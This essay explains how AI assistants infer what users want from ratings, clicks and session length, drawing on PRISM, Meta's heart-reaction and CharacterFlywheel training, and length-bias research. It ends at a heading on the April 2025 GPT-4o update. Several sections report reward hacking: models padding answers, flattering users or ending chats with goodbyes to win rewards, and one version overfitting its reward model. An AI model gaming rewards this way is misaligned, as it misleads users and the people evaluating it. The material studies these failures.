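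Evans and colleagues also have to make the same kind of assumptions. Their algorithm looks for only three kinds of error: false beliefs, hyperbolic discounting and random slips. It starts by treating every value within a chosen range as equally likely, and the 0.59 rises if large random slips are treated as less likely from the start. Most importantly, it counts the walker's undiscounted view as her preference and the pull of the donuts as an error, and no route she walks could show that to be wrong. Comparing the results with human judgments is reasonable in such a familiar setting, but the human judges may share the assumption. Evans and colleagues named finding a better standard as a priority.

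Even a correct model of someone's bias may not be enough to identify what they want. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2024) assume that the observer knows exactly how a person discounts future rewards and has unlimited records of her behaviour. In their example, buying a gym membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16, and enjoying the results 30. Under hyperbolic discounting, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start. Once she is a member, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so a naive planner buys the membership but doesn't exercise.

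Imagine a second person who gets a pleasure of 1 from buying memberships, dislikes exercise by 1, and gets nothing from the results. For her, buying is also worth 1 and exercising is also worth −1. The two behave identically, including how often they would make random mistakes. But without the discounting, exercise is worth 14 to the first person and −1 to the second, so a helpful assistant should push the first to go to the gym and leave the second alone. Skalse and Abate prove that every reward function has such a counterpart in nearly all environments of the type they study, which end after a limited number of steps. Some counterparts will be implausible, but an observer could give those less weight only by assuming something about what people usually want.

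A model of bias can be learned from examples instead of chosen in advance. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) trains on demonstrations whose true rewards are already known, then applies the learned relationship between behavior and rewards to new demonstrations by people who behave in the same way. The method therefore relies on assumptions about the training examples instead. To use it for Nora, someone would first have to find users like her whose real attitude to praise was already known.

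People may also still be finding out what works for them. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who watches someone get better at pursuing her goals. It proves that some methods recover her preferences under certain assumptions about how she learns, and that in other settings no method can guarantee this. If Nora's taste for praise fades as she becomes a better judge of her drafts, her early clicks are misleading even though she felt no internal conflict when she made them.

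### Letting the person say what counts as an error

The engineer could let Nora decide which of her tendencies are errors. Armstrong proposed this in *Learning (meta-)preferences*, a blog post about how an AI might infer human preferences. The AI would start from a person's revealed preferences and correct them with a bias term that depends entirely on her higher-order preferences, so a tendency counts as a bias only if she endorses treating it as one. The impulse behind Nora's clicks is a bias if she would rather not be moved by praise, but if she is happy to be moved by it, the engineer should not correct for the impulse, however irrational it looks to him.

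This rule settles whose normative assumption to use, but not how large the impulse is. Suppose Nora disowns the impulse. Its size might be 1.35, which leaves a true value of −0.5, or only 0.2, which leaves 0.65. In the second case, she would still want some praise after the assistant corrected for the impulse.

Conflicts between preferences are harder to resolve. Armstrong assumes for simplicity that higher-order preferences always override lower ones, but this rule doesn't rank preferences at the same level. Nora wants not to be moved by praise, because it makes her stop revising. But on a bad day she needs encouragement to open the document at all, so she also wants praise to keep moving her. Both are second-order desires about the same first-order desire, so she would need a third-order preference to settle the conflict, perhaps that encouragement should move her while she is writing a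 first draft but not while she is judging a final one. If she has such a preference, the proposal works fairly well and gives the assistant a more useful instruction than "stop flattering me".

She may never have thought about it, though. The engineer could ask, but the post warns that an AI can influence which higher-order preferences people endorse through the questions it chooses. "Do you want honest feedback?" and "Do you want to feel discouraged?" would probably lead Nora to different third-order preferences. Armstrong suggests relying on data the AI could not have influenced, such as the person's behaviour over the previous year. That protects against manipulation, but an old record may contain nothing about a conflict she hasn't yet noticed.

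Higher-order preferences can also be wrong about particular cases. Many people would endorse the principle that an option they don't choose shouldn't affect their choice among the others. The post illustrates this with a joke in which the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser orders apple pie over blueberry, then switches to blueberry when he hears that there is also cherry. But a polite guest who takes the second-largest slice of cake breaks the same principle, since she would have taken a smaller slice if the largest had not been there. An AI that knew only the general principle would treat her choice as a mistake to correct, but most people would side with her. Armstrong treats this judgment as a still higher preference that protects the first-order choice.

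Armstrong also notes that a desire to avoid procrastination is good, but not if it reduces imagination too much. He leaves open how to weigh a preference against a preference about preferences. His later paper with Mindermann adds that people have blind spots about their own biases, and that their assessments of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions. An engineer therefore can't count on reflection to give a single fixed answer.

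### When a longer session is worse

Conversation length raises the same problem as ratings, and a simple model shows where the inference fails. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) consider an online platform that sincerely tries to make its users happy but can observe only how long they stay. They compare it to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

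In the model, a user sees one item after another, such as posts or videos. Her impulsive side, system 1, reacts to each item at once, and if the item appeals to it she goes on to the next without thinking. Otherwise her deliberate side, system 2, decides whether to stay. System 2 also decides whether to visit at all, knowing that system 1 may take over. Four quantities determine what happens:

- *v̄* is the average value of an item to system 2, for as long as she still wants more.
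- *W* is the value of what she could be doing elsewhere in the time one item takes.
- *q* is the probability, after each item, that system 2 still wants more.
- *p* is the probability that an item hooks system 1, which the paper calls its moreishness.

A session has two phases. At first she is getting what she came for, which lasts for 1/(1 − *q*) items on average and brings a net *v̄* − *W* from each. Then system 2 has had enough, but system 1 may keep her there for another *p*/(1 − *p*) items, each of which costs her *W* and brings nothing. Adding the phases gives the expected length *T* and expected net benefit *S* of a visit:

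$$T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p} \qquad\qquad S = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

If *S* would be negative, she stays away and both are zero. Here are some results for *v̄* = 3 and *W* = 1:

| Content | *q* | *p* | Items per session | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Interest lasts longer | 0.75 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| More moreish | 0.5 | 2/3 | 4 | 2 |
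| More moreish still | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 0 |

From the starting point, the platform can double the average session length in two ways, one of which doubles the user's benefit while the other halves it. If the platform keeps adding moreishness, sessions keep getting longer until *p* reaches 0.8, where the visit is worth nothing to her. Beyond that she quits altogether, which would be hard to explain from session lengths that had just reached their highest level.

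Some moreishness can benefit the user. In another of the paper's examples, content that appeals more to system 1 is also more valuable to system 2. If *v̄* is 3 + *p* and *q* stays at 0.5, the user's benefit rises from 4 to about 4.2 as *p* goes from 0 to 0.29, then falls. A platform that maximized session length would raise *p* to about 0.85, where the benefit is zero.

Sessions can also get longer while benefiting the user less, even without temptation. Suppose *p* is 0, the value of each item falls from 3 to 1.5, and *q* rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The average session grows from 2 items to 5, but the benefit drops from 4 to 2.5. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. An assistant that takes five exchanges to produce a grant budget it could have written in one would have the same effect, and Nora might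 deliberately stay to the end.

The model fits a video feed better than a chat, because in a chat Nora has to type something before she gets another answer. The researchers assume that having to choose what comes next interrupts a user's system 1, but that previews of the options can hook it again. Suggested follow-up questions at the end of an assistant's answers might have a similar effect. If each of three suggestions independently has a 20% chance of hooking Nora, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%.

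Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly count only system 2's benefit as the user's benefit. Shirali likewise separates the music listener's reward from her impulse. Both models rest on a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann described. That assumption is easier to accept for someone who can't stop scrolling than for someone who planned to work all evening and had a good conversation instead.

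### Evidence that could separate the accounts

A platform could distinguish the two ways of doubling a session by collecting a few survey answers about how worthwhile each session was and comparing long sessions with short ones. Where interest lasts longer, every item brings a net benefit of 2, so a session of 4 items is worth 8 and a session of 12 is worth 24. In the moreish case with *p* = 2/3, the paper's equations give an average of about 2.4 for a session of 4 items, 0.2 for 10, and −1.2 for 12. Satisfaction that rises and then falls with session length suggests that the content is valuable but hard to leave.

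The platform could also ask people how long they had meant to stay. In the moreish case, they wanted 2 items and consumed 4, and the difference of 2 gives *p* directly. Kleinberg and colleagues warn against simply minimizing this regretted use, since it would be zero if nobody used the platform.

Some behaviour also helps show what users want on reflection. If sessions get longer while fewer people come back, the extra time probably isn't doing users much good. A suggested break has little effect on people who still want more, but it lets those who were staying only on impulse leave. Many departures at the break are therefore a sign of moreish content, which people keep consuming on impulse. Users who switch on such breaks for themselves are trying to limit their own impulsive use. Interpreting these signs requires some prior idea of how breaks affect people, which, according to the paper,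 designers can't get from the data alone.

Interventions don't reveal every kind of bias. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) proves that biased and unbiased users can be impossible to tell apart by their actions, however long they are observed. A block of interventions that carry no reward solves this for confirmation bias, where the distortion depends on what the person already believes. Nora's impulse stays at 1.35 whatever she believes, so that result doesn't guarantee that the engineer could detect it this way.

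Another approach is to compare two reactions that contain different amounts of impulse. *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) gives each item an enrichment value and a temptation value, and assumes that people weigh enrichment more heavily when they rate something than when they choose it. Suppose choices are weighted 25% toward enrichment and 75% toward temptation, and ratings are the reverse. A video that scores 5 in choices and 3 in ratings then has an enrichment of 2 and a temptation of 6. But if ratings weigh the two equally, the same scores imply an enrichment of −1 and a temptation of 7. Changing the assumption about how people rate is enough to change the video from mildly good for the viewer to bad for her.

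Anwar and colleagues found that recommendations based on their method gave simulated users more enrichment than those based on clicks or ratings alone. They also used real film ratings from the MovieLens dataset, but had to simulate the clicks and assumed that temptation played no part in the ratings. That assumption may be fair for someone rating a film on a website that doesn't show films, but it is doubtful for Nora, whose thumbs-up for a compliment is itself impulsive.

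The engineer could instead show her the same 100 pairs again a day later and ask which answer she would rather have had. If the taste account is right, she should still pick the flattering answer about 70 times. If the temptation account is right and the impulse has worn off overnight, only the −0.5 remains, and she should pick it about 38 times. This prediction assumes that the impulse fades faster than the value, which seems plausible for a compliment. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that asks for a second evaluation when it detects a later event that may be related to the conversation, rather than after a fixed delay. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) also recommends following people over time, measuring their wellbeing as well as recording what they do.

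Asking Nora why she clicked would be quicker but less reliable. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), people ranked urgency as the most important influence on whether they wanted AI help with their writing. But urgency had almost no relation to their choices, while the effort involved had a correlation of 0.6 with them. People mentioned urgency in 20% of the reasons they gave at the time and 66% of the reflections they wrote afterwards, so their accounts of their own behaviour became less accurate on reflection. They may still have been right about what they would like their choices to depend on.

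Nora may instead have no settled view about praise. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that many ratings, especially on complex questions about values, express no real preference, and suggests checking whether a person's attitude is consistent. If she picked the flattering answer 70 times on Monday, 45 on Tuesday and 60 on Wednesday, the engineer would do better to ask her what she is trying to write than to keep estimating how much she values a compliment.

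## What users say about answer length and what their ratings reward

Nora also asks for short answers but scores the long ones higher. This is easier to study than her fondness for praise, because length can be measured by counting words. The best evidence comes from PRISM, a public dataset in which people first said what they cared about in an AI's answers and then rated real ones.

### What the ratings reward

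Chen and colleagues analysed 29,347 rated answers from PRISM's 1,396 participants. Each participant opened up to seven conversations, each with a prompt of their own. Up to four of the 21 models answered each prompt, and the participant scored every answer from 1 to 100. The researchers compared each answer only with the others to the same prompt, so generous raters and easy questions can't distort the results. They also adjusted for which model wrote the answer and where it appeared on the screen.

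Of the twelve text features they measured, length had the strongest association with ratings. These are some of the changes that went with one standard deviation more of a feature, with the others held constant:

| Feature | Change in rating (points) |
|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 |
| Relevance to the prompt | +3.69 |
| Refusals and "as an AI" disclaimers | −2.14 |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 |
| Phrases of caution | +0.05 |

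The length scale is logarithmic, so going from 30 words to 60 counts as much as going from 60 to 120. The gap between a participant's highest and lowest scores for one prompt was typically 52 points, so length affected ratings but didn't determine most of them by itself.

The survey at the start didn't ask about length, and the priorities it did record poorly predicted which text features people rewarded. An increase of one standard deviation in a priority's stated importance raised the weight on the matching feature (for helpfulness, relevance to the prompt) by an average of only 0.09 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero (95% confidence interval −0.08 to 0.25). This is partly because some features were poor measures of the priorities. Phrases of caution, for example, had almost no relation to how safe people thought an answer was.

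The participants were crowdworkers in short sessions, and the models date from late 2023. The models were also instructed to stay under 50 words, as Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *PRISM-X*, a follow-up study. The median answer was 57 words. So the ratings show that people tend to prefer, say, 80 words to 40, but are weak evidence about whether Nora would prefer 600 to 200.

### What a request for brevity predicts

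After each conversation, participants could comment in their own words. Chen and colleagues searched these comments for phrases such as "too long" or "more detail". The search found requests for shorter answers from 7% of participants and for longer answers from 24%. The word limit probably explains much of that imbalance.

These requests, unlike the survey answers, helped predict how much weight participants gave length in their ratings. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight when they rated later ones. A person's net share is the share of their other conversations with a request for shorter answers, minus the share with a request for longer ones. The length weight was 6.16 points lower at a net share of 1 than at a net share of 0.

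Suppose two people have each had five other conversations. The first asked for brevity in one of them, the second asked in all five, and neither ever asked for longer answers. The paper doesn't give the length weight for someone with a net share of zero, so this estimate uses the overall figure of 5.56 instead. The first person's weight is then about 5.56 − 0.2 × 6.16 = 4.3, most of the usual reward for length. The second person's is about 5.56 − 6.16 = −0.6, close to indifference.

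The second figure is a long extrapolation. One standard deviation of the net share is only about 0.13, so hardly anyone can have asked every time, and the relationship may not be linear that far out. When the researchers counted only requests from before the rated conversation, the coefficient was −3.50, which implies that even a user who asked every time would reward length by about 2 points.

Either way, someone who sometimes asks for brevity will probably still rate longer answers higher, though by a smaller margin than other people do, so Nora's record is fairly ordinary. An engineer who sees both her request and her ratings needn't conclude that one of them is false.

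Oddly, requests made in the same conversation, just after the ratings, had no detectable relation to the length weight. Perhaps people complain about length when the best answer was also the longest and could have been trimmed, but the study doesn't test this.

The rules for detecting requests also made errors. An independent coder read 222 of the comments and judged about three-quarters of the requests flagged by the rules to be real. But the rules caught only an estimated 22% of requests for shorter answers and 18% of requests for longer ones. The 7% and 24% are therefore probably too low, and the errors could have made the coefficient either too high or too low.

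### Why knowing the person adds so little

Chen and colleagues then tried to predict which of two answers a participant had scored higher, in conversations held out from training. A simple model trained on everyone's ratings was right 65.8% of the time. Adding a participant's own requests from other conversations raised accuracy by 0.13 percentage points. Replacing the simple model with a more flexible one, still without personal information, raised it by 1.11 points.

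People seem to differ in how much they reward length. On a scale that adjusts for how widely each person spreads their scores, the average weight on length was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If the weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of people would rate the shorter of two otherwise similar answers higher.

They are hard to identify. The typical participant had six conversations, and a person's weight on length varied about as much from one conversation to the next as it did between people. When the researchers estimated each person's feature weights from two random halves of their conversations, the two sets of estimates were almost unrelated. In simulations where the differences between people were real, the expected correlation between halves was still only 0.044 for length. By the Spearman–Brown formula for pooling noisy measurements, each person would have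 to rate around 60 conversations before real differences made up half of the variation in the estimates. Many users have that many conversations in a few months, but few of them rate every answer.

Written requests avoid this problem, but most participants never made one that the rules could detect, so the rules had no basis for adjusting to them. A better pooled model helps with all participants. For example, it can learn that length matters more after a long prompt, a pattern that held across participants.

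PRISM-X tested personalization on actual answers. Kirk and colleagues brought back 530 participants two years later and had them chat with four versions of Llama, an open model, without telling them which was which. The first was the original, and the second had further training on everyone's PRISM ratings. The third had the same kind of training plus a small set of learned numbers for each participant. The fourth was the original with a description of the participant in its prompt.

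| Version | Chosen as best first answer | Rating compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on ratings, with personal numbers | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Trained on everyone's ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Original | 22.0% | n/a |
| Personal description in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |

About three-quarters of the gain in ratings came from the training that ignored who the participant was. Part of the gain was due to longer answers. Answers were supposed to stay under 50 words, but training on the ratings still made the model write more. First answers averaged about 355 characters from the two trained versions, 306 from the original and 262 from the version with a personal description. Each extra 100 characters, or perhaps 17 words, multiplied an answer's odds of being chosen by 1.57, which would raise the chance for one of four otherwise equal answers from 25% to about 34%. After adjusting for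 length, the personally trained version kept a significant advantage over the original, while the other trained version's advantage shrank more. The version with a personal description did worse mostly because its answers were shorter.

The poor showing of personal descriptions may not carry over to stronger assistants, since Kirk and colleagues used small models and didn't optimize the prompts. Nor is PRISM-X an independent check on Chen and colleagues, because the participants came from the same pool. But it does make one explanation for the gap less likely, which is that people keep changing their minds about what they want. Shown the description of a good AI that they had written in 2023, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. (People may be inclined to agree with their own words, of course, and 47% did make edits.)

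### Saying and showing in other tasks

Two other experiments compared what people say with what they choose, and both came out in favour of choices, though by small margins.

In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, 50 participants made 750 choices between pairs of invented email scenarios, and wrongly named urgency as their main reason for wanting help. A simple scoring rule based on their stated rankings of four factors correctly predicted 57.7% of the choices, slightly fewer than a rule that weighted all four equally (58.9%). A rule based on their behaviour correctly predicted 61.3%.

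This is weaker evidence against asking people than it looks. People ranked urgency only slightly above effort, with average ranks of 2.06 and 2.18, but the stated-preference rule gave urgency 40% of the weight and effort 30%. The rule also used the same weights for everyone. The researchers apparently tested the behavioural rule on the same 750 choices they used to set its weights, which gives it an advantage.

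*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) reports a cleaner comparison, with money at stake. Its 267 participants chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose on their behalf. Later they made 13 new choices. Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 74% of the new choices correctly from the old choices and 71% from the written instructions, compared with 65% when it knew nothing about the person. Two well-selected earlier choices were as useful as the instructions.

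The instructions fell short mainly because people found them hard to write. When Claude wrote a description of each person from the 13 earlier choices, predictions based on it were right 73% of the time. Those descriptions averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for the participants' own.

| Study | Baseline | From statements | From behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues: ratings of answers | 65.8% | 65.6% (survey priorities), 65.9% (written requests) | 65.8% (personal feature weights) |
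| *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*: emails | 58.9% | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Ellis and Huang: lotteries | 65% | 71% | 74% |

Choices seem to work better when future decisions resemble past ones and people can't easily say how they weigh things up. In the lottery experiment, the two methods did about equally well for participants whose choices fitted standard economic theory, and the advantage of choices grew the more often a participant departed from it. Statements work better when someone can name a concrete feature, such as length, and has left only a short, noisy record of choices. Statements were also the better guide for 28% of the lottery participants, while choices were better for 46%.

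Letting users pick the method doesn't solve the problem. Among participants for whom the choice made a difference, 56% delegated to the more accurate agent, which is not significantly better than chance. A company's choice of model matters too. When instructions and past choices pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49%.

Combining the two might work better. An assistant could draft an instruction from Nora's record, such as "short emails, but full working for budgets", and let her correct it. Ellis and Huang tested the drafting but not the correcting.

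All three studies also count a prediction as right if it matches what the person later chose or rated. If a participant had written that she wanted to gamble less than she usually does, an agent that obeyed her would have scored lower. The experiments therefore measure how well each method predicts behaviour, and can't show which comes closer to what people would endorse on reflection. Ellis and Huang similarly say that the true preferences of people who overweight the present can be unclear.

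### Correcting for length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied three sets of preference data and found that reward models mostly learned to favour longer answers. On WebGPT, a set of questions and long answers, training increased the average answer from 100 tokens (word fragments) to 230. When the researchers compared answers of similar length, only 2% of the improvement in reward remained. They then replaced the reward model with a reward based only on length, up to a target. In simulated comparisons, the resulting model beat the model from before this training 56% of the time, compared with 58% for normal training.

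Automatic scoreboards had the same weakness. AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which one AI model judges the answers of others, gave a version of GPT-4 a win rate of 22.9% when it had instructions to be concise and 64.3% when it had instructions to be detailed. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, corrected this by fitting the judge's decisions with three terms:

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\big(\text{model} + \phi \tanh(\Delta L / s) + \text{instruction}\big)$$

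Here σ converts a score into a probability, Δ*L* is the difference in length between the two answers, *s* is the standard deviation of such differences, and φ is the weight the judge gives to length. The tanh function flattens, so extra words count for less once the gap is large. The correction sets Δ*L* to zero and recalculates the win rate. If the model and instruction terms add to 0.2 and the length term is 0.6, the win rate falls from 69% to 55%.

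The correction narrowed GPT-4's range to between 41.9% and 51.6%. It also raised the benchmark's correlation with Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes, from 0.94 to 0.98. This suggests that the AI judge had favored longer answers more than those users did, though the users may favor them too.

Correcting a scoreboard for length doesn't change how an assistant writes, so developers now also correct the reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, still describes exploiting writing style, especially length, as the most common way for models to raise their reward without giving better answers. But some recent reward models favour concise answers. In tests on school maths problems reported in *One Bias After Another* (2026), an older reward model preferred the correct solution to an incorrect one 83.7% of the time when the correct solution was wordy and 49.5%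 when it was concise. For a newer model from AllenAI, the figures were 56.2% and 81.2%. Removing the influence of length raised the newer model's score on wordy solutions to 75.5%. The older model's score fell to 46.6%, close to chance, which suggests that it had been relying on length.

The simplest correction during training is a penalty for each token. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) showed that this can replace one fault with another. With the penalty, a small Llama model's answers shrank from 204 tokens to 170, but its average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty had caused neither change. This may be partly because expressions of doubt take up words, so a model trained to be brief drops them, and reward models tend to score the result as confident.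 Nora's assistant did something similar when it answered "£7,059" without showing which reading of the overhead rule it had used.

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found that none reported enough to show that a bias had gone away instead of moving elsewhere. They recommend training a model with the corrected reward and then checking at least its length, confidence and sycophancy. Newer methods look better at controlling length. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), standard training doubled the average length of a model's answers on one benchmark, from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. The paper's method kept the average at 1,178 while raising the benchmark score from 77.2 to 92.8. Length and benchmark score alone can't rule out the kind of shift Lamparth and colleagues describe.

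### Is rewarding length a mistake?

PRISM participants may have good reason to prefer 80 words to 40, since at that length the extra words often contain something useful. Participants tended to see longer answers as more informative and as covering more viewpoints. They also gave length more weight when the topic was controversial or their own prompt was long, which is when a fuller answer is likely to help. In PRISM-X, specificity predicted ratings better than any other quality after adjusting for length. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024), answers with more information won more often, although the judges were AI models.

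The preference for longer answers may also have limits. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a multilingual study, found that it weakened when the difference in length passed 100 words, possibly because the longest answers contained gibberish.

But an answer that seems more informative isn't always more useful. *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026) found that each extra 100 words in an AI tutor's explanation was associated with about 20% lower odds that the student's reply showed understanding and about 10% higher odds that it showed renewed confusion. Harder problems may have led to both longer explanations and more confusion, so this doesn't prove that length was the cause. Evidence on whether longer answers are less accurate is mixed. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) cites some studies that found more errors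 in the later parts of long answers and another that found no more fabrications in longer descriptions.

Length looks like a reasonable clue to quality when a person is choosing between two answers that nobody has padded to win. Training on it is riskier. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes how a model can then raise its reward by writing more, even if its answers don't improve.

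The engineer could test whether Nora responds to length or to the number of facts by showing her two sets of paired answers. In the first set, both answers in a pair contain the same facts, but one is shorter. In the second, both are the same length, but one contains more facts. If she prefers the shorter answer in the first set and the one with more facts in the second, her request was about padding, and her ratings are consistent with it.

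## Training a model on the reactions of millions of users

An engineer with one user can run small tests of this kind. A company with hundreds of millions of users usually pools their reactions instead, trains one model on them, and gives that model to everyone. Nora's thumbs-up for a compliment then very slightly affects how warmly the assistant responds to a stranger's cover letter.

The pipeline has six steps:

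1. Choose a reaction that is common enough to learn from and seems to reflect satisfaction.
2. Train a user-signal model to predict which answers will get that reaction.
3. Combine its score with other rewards, such as those for helpfulness and safety.
4. Update the assistant so that it writes answers with higher combined scores.
5. Run an A/B test, which gives the new version to a random group of users and compares them with a group that still has the old one.
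6. Release the new version if it does better, collect reactions to it, and start again.

Meta has described two projects of this kind in detail, one for its general assistant and one for its social chatbots.

### Training on hearts

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a message to add a heart, and they do so for about one message in a thousand. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, chose to train on this reaction partly because people who gave hearts tended to come back. New users whose share of hearts was ten percentage points higher on the first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The same difference in thumbs up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs down with 7% lower odds. The comparison adjusts for first-day use, but people who enjoy chatbots may still give more hearts and return more often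 whether or not the answers help them.

The team then assembled a million examples, each with up to ten turns of conversation, an answer, and a label of 1 if the user had given a heart and 0 if not. Answers with hearts made up 10% of these examples instead of 0.1%, to give the model enough of them to learn from. Silence and dislike get the same label, so if Nora never uses hearts, every answer she receives is labeled 0, including the one that saved her application.

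The resulting user-signal model gave a higher score to an answer with a heart than to one without a heart about 85% of the time. Its average scores for ten earlier versions of the chatbot also predicted the change in hearts when real users tried those versions, with a correlation of 0.95. But it was poor at telling accurate answers from inaccurate ones. It also marked down justified refusals, because people seldom give a heart to a refusal. Filtering the training data barely reduced that bias, so the team relied on a separate safety reward to counter it.

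To update the assistant, the researchers had it write four answers to each prompt and trained it to write more like the one with the highest reward. A penalty kept it from drifting too far from the original model. This selection can quickly amplify a small tendency. If 1% of answers contain a goodbye and those answers always get higher rewards than the others, about 3.9% of the selected answers (1 − 0.99⁴) will contain one.

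The team trained three versions of the assistant, each with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness, as hired annotators judged it, and 0.3 on safety. The weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

This example uses invented scores to show what such a change can do. Nora asks whether her opening paragraph works. A plain answer says that the second sentence is weak, and scores 2.0 for helpfulness and 0.5 for hearts. A gushing answer calls the paragraph wonderful and mentions the second sentence in passing, and scores 1.8 for helpfulness and 1.3 for hearts. Both are equally safe, so safety doesn't affect the comparison.

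| Weight on hearts | Plain answer | Gushing answer | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 × 2.0 = 1.40 | 0.7 × 1.8 = 1.26 | Plain |
| 0.1 | 1.40 + 0.05 = 1.45 | 1.26 + 0.13 = 1.39 | Plain |
| 0.3 | 1.40 + 0.15 = 1.55 | 1.26 + 0.39 = 1.65 | Gushing |

The choice flips at a weight of 0.175, even though the plain answer is still more helpful by the same amount. Meta's setup was less direct because it applied each reward to its own set of prompts. The rewards therefore conflicted in their effects on the model's general habits rather than in the scoring of each answer.

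Here is what happened to the real versions:

| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts from users, compared with weight 0 | n/a | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose from about 1,000 per million prompts to 1,097 in one case and 1,280 in the other. The larger gain is very unlikely to be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the smaller gain is about 0.7% to 19%, which is probably too narrow because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one person may send many.

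Han and colleagues summarize the result as more hearts "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", which is generous because helpfulness fell, though the loss was moderate. Under the helpfulness model, a gap of 0.25 on the Bradley–Terry scale gives the answer from the version without hearts about a 56% chance of being preferred.

The goodbyes appeared because people often use hearts to close a conversation on a friendly note. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart. At the highest weight, the assistant sometimes ended conversations for no reason, answering a greeting with a farewell or repeatedly saying goodbye to someone typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. The researchers suggest rewarding hearts only when an answer's helpfulness score is already high, which would still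 allow "bye" where a user expects it.

Besides saying goodbye too often, which is easy to spot and count, the model became more cheerful and exclamatory in general, while its answers stayed about the same length. Heart reactions increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Some of those users may have wanted this warmth, but the test measured success by the same reaction the model had learned to attract, so it couldn't show whether people would endorse the change later.

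### Fifteen versions of a social chatbot

Meta's other project repeated the cycle many times. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model behind the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The stated goal was engagement, measured by breadth and depth. Breadth is how regularly people engaged during the test week, and depth is how much they engaged, counting only those who engaged at all.

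The main reward came from trained annotators, who ranked pairs of answers by how engaging they were. User-signal models supplied additional scores. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch raised both measures in week-long A/B tests, with best gains of 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Users would probably approve of some other changes. Unnecessary refusals in their conversations fell from over 20% to under 5%, and preachy answers became less common. Other skills got worse, at least before launch. Version 7 scored 50.5% on MATH, a set of competition problems, compared with 68.0% for the baseline Llama model.

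As in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, higher engagement could mean that people were better off or worse off, and a week-long test can't show which.

Version 12 failed even by the project's own measure. Before each release, the team checked how often a reward model scored the new version's answers higher than the old one's. Version 12 won 70.7% of the time on prompts from user traffic, well above the usual 50% to 65%, but only 43.7% of the time on prompts from internal traffic. In the live test, breadth rose by only 0.05% and depth fell by 2.9%. The assistant had learned to write answers that got high scores from the reward model but that people did not find more engaging.

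Nie and colleagues responded by treating very high scores as a warning. They now want win rates below 65%, ideally around 60%, and they look for large differences between the two kinds of traffic. The same failure could have occurred without thumbs-up data, because a model can also overfit to a reward based on annotators' rankings.

But the team did find four biases that made thumbs-up models unsuitable as a direct training target:

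- Users often skip the thumbs-up when the assistant asks a clarifying question and give it to the concrete answer that follows. The model therefore favours long answers over useful questions.
- They tend to press it at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common, so it favours flattery.
- The ratio of positive to negative ratings differs between activities, such as romantic role-play and image generation. A model can predict ratings by recognizing the activity instead of judging the answer.
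- It gives too much weight to how satisfied the user seemed earlier in the conversation.

The first bias would affect Nora directly. If she asks how much overhead she can claim, the best reply may be "Is the cap 15% of the whole grant or of direct costs?" She would probably answer that question without rating it, then give a thumbs-up to the reply with the number.

Nie and colleagues kept two user signals, thumbs up and whether the person replied within ten minutes, but used them only to help choose among candidate answers for the training data. They also showed that fixing the reward isn't always enough. When they removed every emoji from the text given to the reward model, the average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the assistant imitated the earlier messages in each conversation. They had to clean up the training prompts too.

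### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

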